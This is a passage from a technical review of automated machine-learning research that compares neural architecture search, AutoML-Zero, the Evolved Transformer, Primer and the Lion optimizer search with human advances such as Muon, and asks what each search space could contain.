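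Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The worst got 96.18% of the test images right and the best 97.56%. Part of that narrow spread is noise, because retraining a network from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. When the researchers replaced the operations with a deliberately inferior set, accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points.

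Yu and colleagues point out that such ties could mean either that almost every network in the space is good or that the searches missed much better ones. A sample of 214 is too small to show which is true, since it would probably not include an exceptional network that turns up once in 10,000 draws.

### A space with every network trained

Ying and colleagues kept their cells small so that they could test every one. A cell has at most seven nodes, including its input and output, and at most nine connections. Each inner node is one of three operations. There are 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to specify such a cell, but most are invalid or duplicate another, leaving about 423,000 distinct cells. Ying and colleagues built a network from each cell by repeating it nine times in a fixed skeleton. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, three times at each of four training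 lengths, for a total of more than five million training runs.

With the table, anyone can replay a search by looking results up. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, did this for several searchers and averaged over hundreds of repetitions. Their results are the middle three rows below, and the others come from Ying and colleagues:

| How the cell was chosen | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images |
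|---|---|---|
| By hand, modeled on Inception | 92.95% | 705 |
| By hand, modeled on ResNet | 93.12% | 688 |
| Random search, 2,000 networks | 93.66% | 634 |
| Evolution, 2,000 networks | 93.97% | 603 |
| Every cell trained once, best on held-back images | 94.18% | 582 |
| Cell with the best average on the test images | 94.32% | 568 |

The fifth row shows what a search with unlimited effort would achieve. It misses the best cell by 0.14 points because a single training run is a noisy measure.

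After random search had tried 2,000 networks, better searching could have gained about another half a point, or two thirds of a point if the measurements had also been perfect. With this training procedure, the space had little improvement left for anyone to find. Even a brilliant researcher could not have found a cell in it with only 500 errors, because it doesn't contain one.

Wen and colleagues describe the same half point as "a large margin for improvement over random search". That is defensible by the standards of the field, since AmoebaNet-A's lead over the controller's network on CIFAR-10 was 0.07 points. Of the improvement available over the ResNet-like cell, random search found 45% and evolution found 71%. Wen and colleagues' own method, which trains 172 random networks, learns to predict the accuracy of the rest and trains the most promising ones, did better still. It came close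 to the result of the exhaustive search after about 1,000 networks. So random search was weak here as well, but it could fall short by no more than the improvement available in the space.

Ying and colleagues calculate that a random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the best cell or one of the 11 others that are statistically about as good, so 2,000 draws would include one of them only about 4% of the time. Random search almost always missed these cells but still came within a percentage point of their accuracy.

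The table also let Yu and colleagues check the shared-weight scores that weight-sharing searches use to judge cells. In ten runs on this space, the best cell that ENAS found had an accuracy of 92.54%, below both hand-designed cells. They estimated that ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random search on the same budget. When they replaced its shared-weight scores with the true accuracies from the table, its best result rose to 94.04% and its chance of beating random search rose to 90%.

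This experiment can tell the explanations apart because only the test changed. The shared-weight scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At least some of the poor results from low-compute searches in these years occurred because the programs tried good networks but scored them too low.

### Larger and more varied spaces

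The negative results came mostly from small datasets and tightly restricted spaces. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, moved the comparison to ImageNet and to three much larger spaces, built around networks designed for phones. Their searcher, TuNAS, uses reinforcement learning with a more careful form of weight sharing, and its reward combines accuracy with speed. They compared its results with those of 250 random networks that ran at nearly the same speed:

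| Networks in the space, at most | Average random network | Best of 250 random networks | TuNAS | Existing reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

TuNAS beat the best random network by 0.7 points in the smallest space and by 1.6 and 1.7 points in the two larger ones. Random search had the advantage in computation, since one TuNAS run takes about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random networks. So the ties in the earlier studies do not carry over to larger spaces. Random search alone would have reached only 74.8% in the second space, well short of a network the space was known to contain.

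The step from the first space to the second resembles a rediscovery test. In the first, the number of filters in each layer was close to values that an earlier, more compute-intensive search had found. In the second, Bender and colleagues replaced those values with a simple doubling rule and let the search method adjust the filter counts. TuNAS made up for the lost tuning and random search did not, which is direct evidence that TuNAS could find good designs that random search missed.

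It is less clear that the larger spaces contained better networks. TuNAS gained 0.1 points when the space grew ten-million-fold, which is no more than the variation between its runs. The third space isn't comparable, because its networks had to run faster and used newer components. In all three spaces TuNAS roughly matched the reference network, and an earlier search had produced the reference for the first two. Nobody can train all 10²⁸ networks, so there may be much better ones that TuNAS also missed, but the results contain no sign of them.

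### Ideas outside the cells

The count in *NAS-Bench-101* is complete only for one skeleton, three operations and one training procedure. Ying and colleagues chose these limits so that the space would still include cells like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful hand designs. Their table therefore measures the gain available from rearranging the parts of those designs, which was at most 1.2 points over the ResNet-like cell.

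Much larger gains were possible on CIFAR-10. The best cell in the table misclassifies 568 of every 10,000 images, an accuracy of 94.32%. When Yang and colleagues applied their full set of training tricks to eight random networks from the DARTS space, the best of the eight misclassified 185. The comparison is loose, because those networks use other operations and train for much longer, but it leaves little doubt that the search space and its training procedure limited accuracy to 94.32%. One of the tricks, AutoAugment, came from an automated search over ways of distorting the training images, so the same kind of searcher could contribute to a larger gain when applied to a different space.

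The count provides no evidence about ideas that the cells could not express, such as a new operation or a new optimizer, because the search could not have found them.

The fact that so little was left to find around ResNet is weak evidence that little is left elsewhere. Search spaces modeled on the best hand-made designs cover the kinds of designs researchers had already studied most, so we should expect little to be left there even if the rest of the field is full of undiscovered ideas. The case does support the narrower forecast that an automated researcher that only rearranges the standard parts of a well-tuned network will find little, however clever it is.

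### The field by 2025 and 2026

Zoph and Le's paper had set off a boom in architecture search, and the survey by White and colleagues draws on about a thousand papers. The cell spaces are still in use, partly as test problems for other methods. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) includes *NAS-Bench-101* among its benchmarks for general-purpose methods of searching over discrete choices. The *NAS-Bench-101* table makes a good benchmark because a lookup takes almost no compute and the best answer is known, but searching it can't yield a new architecture.

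Research on the search methods has continued too. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (November 2026) still looks for a normal cell and a reduction cell and scores candidates with shared weights. It then independently re-ranks the leading candidates before training the winner at full width, a sensible precaution given what Yu and colleagues found. But the searches that attract the most attention no longer use fixed cells. Karpathy's agent can edit any line of the training code, and other researchers were already using evolution in 2020 to write whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations.

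## Evolving whole learning programs: AutoML-Zero, the Evolved Transformer and Primer

A rediscovery test counts how many known ideas a searcher finds for itself, so it needs a search space that contains plenty of them. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) built such a space, made up of whole learning algorithms written in basic mathematics. Its searcher is plain evolution, which has no papers or public code to copy from.

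### Learning algorithms built from basic mathematics

A program in this space has three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict takes the numbers that describe an example and writes a prediction. Learn receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. During training, the system alternates Predict and Learn, one example at a time. Afterwards it runs only Predict, on held-back examples, and scores the program on its predictions.

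Each instruction applies one of 65 operations to a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sine and random sampling, and left out derivatives. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which uses derivatives to work out how to adjust each weight, so evolution had to assemble the formulas for those adjustments itself.

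AutoML-Zero uses the evolutionary method that produced AmoebaNet-A, starting from a population of empty programs. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one detail of an instruction, such as where it stores its result.

A typical task is to distinguish two of CIFAR-10's ten categories after a random projection has shrunk each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Tasks this small let a single processor core test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so in a few seconds it could test as many candidates as Zoph and Le's search trained in total. The main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days.

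### How rare working programs were

To measure how hard the space is to search, Real and colleagues first tried random search on linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs. They made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and by fixing each function at the known solution's length. Even so, only about one random program in 10⁷ did better than a hand-written linear regressor. On some equally trivial tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

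Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on linear regression, and its lead grew as good programs became rarer. On data generated by a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution still worked. Real and colleagues attribute evolution's lead to partial improvements that survive and serve as the starting point for the next change. Random search has to get the whole program right at once. In the fixed cell spaces, by contrast, an average random network was often nearly as good as a searched one.

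### What evolution found and what it missed

The most striking rediscovery was backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight in a layered network affects the error. Real and colleagues generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks and used evolution to search for a program that fitted it. With a single teacher, the evolved program just contained the teacher's weights. With 100 different teachers, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search found a program that learns the weights by backpropagation. The researchers had made the search much easier, though, by allowing only the 14 operations that such a network uses and by fixing Predict at three instructions and Learn at nine.

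The main search dropped those restrictions and allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. The best program from 20 runs classified 84.06% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a carefully tuned two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also scored highest on three other image datasets. Its success came from four techniques, all of which researchers already knew in some form. Removing weight averaging lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, removing multiplicative interactions by 1.46, removing gradient normalization by 1.20 and removing input noise by 0.16.

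A third set of experiments started from a working two-layer network and changed the task. When training was limited to 10 passes over the data, all 30 runs came up with learning-rate decay. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, and none of 30 did with 800 examples. The same searcher's chance of finding learning-rate decay therefore ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on how much the idea helped on the task, whereas the simple model treats this chance as a fixed number p.

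Real and colleagues do not list what evolution missed, but the operations and memory limits they published make it possible to draw up such a list. All the techniques below were well known by 2020 and fit in the space:

| Technique | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how each weight affects the error | Found, with help |
| Multiplicative interactions | Multiplies inputs by each other | Found |
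| Gradient normalization | Scales each gradient to the same length | Found |
| Weight averaging | Predicts with weights averaged over training | Found |
| Learning-rate decay | Takes smaller steps as training goes on | Found |
| Noise injection | Adds random noise to the data or the network | Found |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network | Not reported, though the noise inside the network resembles it |
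| Momentum | Keeps moving the weights in the direction of recent steps | Not reported |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights slightly at every step | Not reported |
| Layer normalization | Rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | Not reported |
| Skip connections | Adds a layer's input to its output | Not reported |
| A second hidden layer | Makes the network deeper | Not reported |

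Most of the missing techniques are short. Weight decay and a skip connection each take one extra instruction, momentum takes two, and a simple form of dropout takes three. Some famous techniques don't belong on the list because the search could not have produced them. The search space can't express convolutions or batch normalization, and a direct version of the Adam optimizer would need four matrices, but the main search allowed only three.

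The table's count of six out of twelve may understate how well the search did. Real and colleagues describe only the best program and a few recurring adaptations in detail, so other runs may have contained techniques that they didn't mention. Some of the missing techniques might also have been useless here. Skip connections and layer normalization mostly help deep networks, and the search evolved very shallow ones on very small tasks. Their absence may be due as much to the proxy task as to the search method.

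The failed runs are stronger evidence that the search was limited in what it could find. In 7 of the 20 main runs, the best program did no better than a plain two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The search space includes that network, so in those seven runs, five days of evolution on 10,000 processes missed an algorithm at least as good as the best one it found.

Real and colleagues also made the searcher stronger in steps, in a simplified version of the space, and counted how many runs beat a plain neural network. Each row below keeps the upgrades from the rows above it:

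| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Processes exchange programs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skips programs that behave like earlier ones | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Also searches on a second dataset | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Stops weak programs early | 0% | 10% | 53% |

Basic evolution found nothing better than a plain network in any of its 230 runs. With every upgrade and 1,000 processes, more than half the runs found something better. Apart from the second dataset, the upgrades changed only how the search spent its computation, so the basic runs failed because the search was too weak. Anyone who had seen only those runs could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the space contained nothing better than a plain network.

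### The Evolved Transformer

Starting from empty programs, evolution produced programs that performed about as well as a good shallow network. Other searches at Google started from the best human design available. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better Transformer for translation. The search covered a space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, chosen to include the original Transformer, and began with a population of copies of it.

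A translation Transformer has an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The search designed one cell for each. The encoder cell had six blocks and the decoder cell had eight, and each block combined two earlier outputs. For each of those outputs, evolution chose the operation to apply, its size, the normalization and the activation function (a simple formula applied to each value).

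The team couldn't find a proxy task that took little computation and predicted results on the full English–German task, so they searched on the full task itself. A full training run took ten hours on one of Google's TPU chips. To save computation, they trained every candidate briefly and continued only with those that beat the population's average. Of 15,000 candidates, more than 13,000 failed the first of these comparisons. The team trained the best 20 in full and kept the one that performed best.

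The winning architecture, the Evolved Transformer, had wide convolutions and branching paths in the lower part of each cell, along with two activation techniques from earlier papers. The upper part was almost identical to the Transformer. At the model size used in the search, it scored 28.2 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, compared with 27.7 for the Transformer. Its lead was 0.7 points for very small models and 0.2 for large ones. A tuned large version scored 29.8, which beat the previous record by 0.1.

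The paper reports the saving mostly in model size. The Evolved Transformer matched the large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) compared training computation and found that the Evolved Transformer reached the Transformer's quality on a language-modeling benchmark with 1.23 times less. A Transformer with three improvements hand-picked by Google researchers did slightly better, using 1.33 times less.

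Later searches over similar designs produced similar results. In *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), a gradient-based method reached 28.4 BLEU at about the same model size, and *AutoTrans* (2020) reports comparable results with about a thousandth of the GPU time. Rearranging these parts may gain no more than about half a BLEU point. However, the searches also left similar possibilities unexplored, since all of them used layers that people had already designed.

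### Primer

For Primer, So and colleagues broke those layers into low-level operations. They searched over programs in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, built from a set of about 40 operations such as addition, squaring and matrix multiplication. The search could build attention from these operations, but attention was not itself in the set. Each program defined the block that is stacked to form a language model's layers. The optimizer and the rest of the training recipe stayed fixed.

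Working programs were much rarer in this space than in the cell spaces, and 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer could not train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable. The search again started from copies of the Transformer. It tested about 25,000 programs at a model size of about 35 million parameters and stopped the weaker half at each of four checkpoints. Programs ran for just over an hour on average, or about 28,000 TPU hours in total. The team then retrained the best 100.

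A candidate's score was its quality after a fixed amount of computing time, so a change that slowed each training step could still win if the model learned enough more from each step. The two changes that mattered, each a single operation, both slowed the steps but improved learning enough to make up for it. One squared the output of the ReLU activation function, and the other added a convolution that mixes each position's queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and combines) with those of the two positions before it. A model with only these two changes did about as well as the full Primer, and better in one setting. The winning program also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and one that generally made the model worse.

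The saving depends on the comparison:

| Model size | Compared with | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | Original Transformer | 1.7 to 2.1 times |
| 537 million | Original T5 design | 4.2 times |
| 537 million | T5 design with known improvements | 2 times |
| 1.9 billion | Transformer similar to a small GPT-3 | 3 times |

The factor of 2 is the fairest measure of what the search added, because the baseline already included the best hand-made changes that So and colleagues knew to work. They warn that at a fixed model size the ratio grows the longer the baseline trains, so an experimenter could inflate it by training the baseline for longer than necessary. The factor of 4.2 comes from copying a published training run exactly. A factor of 2 is still large compared with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that most individual innovations in the modern Transformer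 were worth a factor of less than 1.5. Primer only matched the improved baseline on T5's original task of filling in missing words, so the gain did not extend to every kind of model.

### Whether the changes work elsewhere

A search can also find changes that work only in the code where it found them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and trained each with the same settings. Most did not meaningfully help, and the ones that did were mostly changes that were minor, added parameters or computation, or were invented in that same codebase.

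The Evolved Transformer was among the changes they tested:

| Measure | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after pre-training (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Summarization | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| English–German translation | 26.62 | 26.58 |

The Evolved Transformer's advantage disappeared on translation, the task its search had optimized. The test may have been a little unfair, because So and colleagues had found that their design worked best with a different learning-rate schedule from the Transformer's. Narang and colleagues deliberately tuned nothing, arguing that a useful change should not depend on such settings. In a side experiment, they tried 25 configurations of another variant, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the ordinary Transformer.

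Most of the changes that failed were designed by people, so poor transfer is a problem for architecture research in general, not one specific to automated search. Because of it, counts of published improvements, whether found by people or programs, overstate the number of real ones.

Primer came out later that year and did better in this respect. It saved computation without extra tuning in all three codebases tested, including the one Narang and colleagues had used, though its own developers, So and colleagues, ran these tests.

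Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 changes, most of them newer, and much larger models. After a statistical correction for testing so many changes at once, two clearly helped at 1.2 billion parameters, but one of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion. Primer's squared ReLU, also among the 19, raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 48.8% at 1.2 billion parameters, too little to be statistically significant after the correction. At 3 billion, it gained 0.9 points in a single run.

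This result doesn't refute Primer's factor of 2. Zhao and colleagues did not test the added convolution, and they measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training instead of the computation saved. Their baseline also used SwiGLU, a newer activation function that So and colleagues thought captured some of the same benefit as squared ReLU. If so, most of the improvement squared ReLU offered in 2021 had already entered the standard recipe through SwiGLU.

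### Does a human starting point keep the search close to home?

Critics can fairly object that a search seeded with the Transformer will find only small variations on it. Evolution is unlikely to find an idea that needs several changes at once. Suppose each mutation has a 1 in 5,000 chance of making a particular one-instruction change. A search that tests 25,000 programs should then try that change about five times. If an idea needs three such changes, and each is harmful without the other two, all three must occur together. The chance of that is 1 in 5,000³, so the same search has about a one in five million chance of trying the idea. Evolution can get around this only if programs with just one or two of the changes are good enough to survive.

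The results look consistent with this arithmetic. Primer's two useful changes are one operation each, and half of the Evolved Transformer is the same as the original Transformer. The results also fit Cunningham and Shetty's conjecture that agents are good at improving on nearby solutions but bad at finding distant ones, although their agents are language models rather than evolutionary searches.

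But a nearby improvement can still be large. The Transformer was four years old when the search found squared ReLU, and thousands of researchers had worked with it. As far as So and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that squaring the activation helped, although trying it meant changing only one line of code. In 2021, people had therefore not exhausted even the easiest improvements to the most studied design in the field.

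The seeded searches provide almost no evidence about distant designs, because they tried hardly any. The closest thing to a test is So and colleagues' control experiment for the Evolved Transformer. They ran the same search three times from random designs instead of copies of the Transformer, with 6,000 candidates per run. The seeded search reached a perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the Transformer itself. The randomly seeded search did worse than both, at 5.23.

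The search space contained the Transformer, and attention was available as a ready-made part, but the search found nothing as good as that design, which people had published two years earlier. Six thousand candidates is a small budget, and a longer run might have succeeded. But since this search missed the one large improvement known to be in its space, its failure to find a second is hardly evidence that none exists.

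## Optimizers: what program search found and what people found

The searches behind the Evolved Transformer and Primer changed the network but not the optimizer. Other Google teams searched for optimizers in 2017 and again in 2023, when the search produced Lion. In October 2024, a few people working by hand came up with Muon for the nanoGPT speedrun, which shows that the automated searches had not found all the good ideas about optimizers. To learn why they missed Muon, we have to check whether their search spaces included it.

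### What an optimizer does

A network learns through many small corrections to its weights. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the error would rise if each weight increased. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts η·g from the weights, where g is the gradient and η (eta) is the learning rate.

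Each batch is a small sample, so its gradient is noisy. Most optimizers therefore use momentum, a running average m of recent gradients. Adam (2014) also keeps a running average v of the squared gradients and moves each weight by η·m/√v. A weight with consistently tiny gradients then moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW, the version that became standard for language models, adds weight decay.

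### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, reused the controller from architecture search and had it write update rules. The controller picks two operands, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results:

Δw = λ·b(u₁(op₁), u₂(op₂))

Here λ is the learning rate. The operands include the gradient, its running average, the signs of both, and Adam's complete update. The controller can feed the result into another round, for up to four rounds in all. The team usually used a subset of the operands and functions, which left between 10⁶ and 10¹¹ possible rules.

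To score a rule, the program used it to train a two-layer image network for five passes over CIFAR-10, which took less than ten minutes. With 100 processors, a search usually finished within a day. Bello and colleagues then tried dozens of the best rules on a larger network for 300 passes.

Many of the good rules contained sign(g)·sign(m), which is 1 if a weight's gradient has the same sign as its running average and −1 if it doesn't. One of them, AddSign, multiplies the gradient by 1 + sign(g)·sign(m), which doubles the weight's step when the signs agree and makes it zero when they disagree. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by about 2.7 when the signs agree and divides it by the same number when they disagree. Bello and colleagues report gains of up to 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet and up to 0.7 BLEU on translation.

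The gains did not carry over to the vision Transformer, a newer kind of image model. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tuned both rules on one, and each reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while AdamW reached 78.9%.

### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues searched over whole programs instead of formulas. A program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables that start at zero. It can use the stored variables in any way, whereas the 2017 search could not change how momentum accumulates. Each statement in a program applies one of about 45 mathematical functions.

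With f functions, n variables and a arguments per statement, there are roughly f^l · n^(a·l) programs of l statements. For 12 statements, five variables and two arguments each, that is about 4 × 10³⁶, not counting the choice of constants. Very few are any good. The team tested more than two million random programs on a task that takes little compute, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

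So the search started from AdamW and used much the same evolutionary method as AutoML-Zero, with a population of 1,000 programs. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten repeated a calculation already scored, so the system trained with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. After five such searches, the team started another round from the best program so far. In total, the search used about 3,000 TPU-days.

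The scores leveled off after about 300,000 programs, but restarting the search from the best program raised them again, so the search had not reached its limit when they leveled off.

The search also did more than tune AdamW's constants. In a control experiment, a search that could mutate only those constants did significantly worse than the full search, even with four times as much computation.

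Chen and colleagues ran the search on two tiny proxy tasks, a three-layer vision Transformer trained on a tenth of ImageNet and a two-layer language model. Each took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. At some point, a search would start finding programs that did better on the proxy but worse on a task 500 times larger, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

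The winning program was a mess. It had 21 statements, including one that subtracted a variable from itself. Clearing out the redundant ones left 12, and people then removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step that made no difference. The result was Lion:

c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Apart from the weight-decay term λ·w, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the data determine only the direction. Lion stores one running average where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory. (The evolved constants work out to about 0.998 in the last line, which the published version rounds to 0.99.)

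The evolved program calculated m/√(m·m) here instead of using the sign function, which was on the list and gives the same answer. AdamW, the starting point, already computes m/√v, so this was a small change.

People had already used signs in a hand-designed optimizer called signSGD. Lion also blends in the current gradient at one rate and updates the running average at another. In the vision test where AdamW reached 78.9%, sign momentum with a single rate reached 78.2% and Lion reached 79.5%. The search made a small but real discovery, because adding a second rate turned a known method that did worse than AdamW into one that did better.

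Chen and colleagues report that their optimizer raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 2 points, cut the computation for pre-training image models by up to five times, and sped up the training of language models with fewer than a billion parameters by up to 2 times. On language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a much larger dataset, they saw no difference in perplexity between it and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam.

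*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) later described another evolutionary search that independently arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept Adam's other parts. This suggests that sign-based updates are easy to find among optimizers similar to Adam. Chen and colleagues' shorter searches also found AdaGrad, an optimizer designed by hand in 2011, and something close to AdaBelief, from 2020. All of these are closely related to Adam.

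### How Muon works

Most of a Transformer's weights sit in matrices, tables in which each row and column belongs to a particular part of a layer. AdamW and Lion mostly treat a matrix as a long list of separate numbers, while Muon uses its row and column structure.

Keller Jordan, who runs the nanoGPT speedrun, introduced Muon there with Jeremy Bernstein. For each weight matrix, Muon updates the momentum matrix in the usual way. It then approximately orthogonalizes that matrix and uses the result to update the weights.

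The momentum matrix can be factored as G = U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V each contain a set of perpendicular directions and S lists the singular values, which measure how strongly G acts along each direction. Orthogonalizing G replaces all the singular values with 1 and leaves U·Vᵀ. Jordan and collaborators found that a few directions dominated the updates that Adam and momentum SGD produce for Transformers. They speculate that the weak directions matter for learning and that orthogonalizing helps by giving them a larger share of each step.

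Computing U, S and V directly is too slow to do at every training step. Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration instead, a method from around 1970 that needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. It divides G by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats this line five times:

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(X·Xᵀ)·X + 2.0315·(X·Xᵀ)²·X

Because (X·Xᵀ)·X equals U·S³·Vᵀ, each pass leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Two directions that start out 50 times apart end up almost equal:

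| Passes | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The values don't settle at 1, because Jordan chose the coefficients to raise small values quickly and found that errors of up to about 0.3 did no harm. Directions with extremely small singular values still fail to reach the target (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*).

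*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the project's code repository, reports that the optimizer improves sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data, by more than 30% and adds less than 3% to running time. Muon cut the speedrun time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on October 4, 2024, according to the record table in *modded nanogpt*, the speedrun's repository. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models, among those trained with Muon.

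### What Muon owes to Shampoo

Muon's main idea was not new in 2024. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, keeps running totals L of G·Gᵀ and R of Gᵀ·G and updates the weights by L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4). *Matrix Optimizers*, a set of online notes, traces what happens when L and R cover only the current gradient. The two outer factors then each contribute S^(−1/2), which cancels the S in the middle:

U·S^(−1/2)·S·S^(−1/2)·Vᵀ = U·Vᵀ

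This is the orthogonalized gradient. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse published the observation in 2024 and suggested using Newton-Schulz iteration to compute the orthogonalized gradient. Adding momentum gives the Muon optimizer.

People also passed over the idea behind Muon for years, even after coming close to it. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, but for other kinds of network and without momentum. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a method that differed from Muon mainly in applying momentum after orthogonalizing instead of before. In their best setup, it lost to well-tuned SGD with momentum.

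### Could Lion's search have written Muon?

The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper lists every function their programs could use. Most, such as sine, square root and sign, act on each entry of a matrix separately. A few reduce a matrix to one number, such as its norm, or flatten two matrices into vectors and combine them into one number. Others blend two matrices entry by entry or rescale a whole matrix. The list has no matrix multiplication, transpose or inverse.

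This rules out Muon at any program length. None of these functions depends on which entries share a row or a column, so shuffling the entries of the gradient matrix, the weights and the stored variables in the same way only shuffles the program's update in that way too. Orthogonalization does depend on which entries share a row or a column. It leaves the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, because that matrix is already orthogonal. If the two 1s are instead in the same row, giving (1, 1) and (0, 0), it turns each 1 into 0.71. With the weights and stored variables at zero, any program in Lion's search space must give the 1s the same update in both cases.

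The same argument rules out Shampoo, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacks the functions for such methods. Bello and colleagues' 2017 search applied every operation entry by entry, so it could not have found Muon either. The 2021 Primer search included matrix multiplication but kept the optimizer fixed.

The search space was too narrow to include Muon, so Muon's absence from the results is not evidence of how well evolution searched or how many ideas were left.

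Adding matrix multiplication and transpose to the list would have made Muon possible to write. Each pass of Newton-Schulz would take about nine statements, and the program would need all five passes written out because the team had left out loops, which didn't help in early trials. With momentum and scaling, that makes about 50 statements, more than twice the length of the raw program that became Lion, so evolution would have had to build it up over dozens of mutations. If the list had also included an inverse square root for matrices, orthogonalizing would take just four statements, since (G·Gᵀ)^(−1/2)·G also equals U·Vᵀ.

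*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon belongs to a family of optimizers that theorists had constructed to explain Lion. Lion blends momentum with the current gradient and sets the size of every entry to 1. Muon, in its usual form, makes the same blend but sets every singular value to roughly 1. The 2023 program search was therefore one orthogonalizing function away from Muon. But somebody would have had to put that function on the list of functions the search could use, and choosing it is most of the insight behind Muon.

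### The case that little was left

The programs missed Muon, but that may not matter much. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that optimizer research as a whole has yielded little since Adam. Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on language models of four sizes, tuning each optimizer separately. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 to 2 times, and sometimes more. Wen and colleagues found that many of these gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, and that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make it up to twice as fast.

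They measured speed-up as the amount of training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. The fastest optimizers all multiply gradients by matrices, as Muon, Shampoo's descendant SOAP, and Kron do. Their advantage shrinks as models grow:

| Model size | Speed-up of the best matrix-based optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | Up to 1.4 times |
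| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | Slightly worse than AdamW |

At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage no longer showed up in benchmark scores. The Muon model averaged 66.98% over ten tests and the AdamW model 67.15%. Lion roughly tied with AdamW in the smaller models but fell increasingly behind as model size grew. By this measure, the 2023 search reduced the memory needed to train language models but didn't make training faster.

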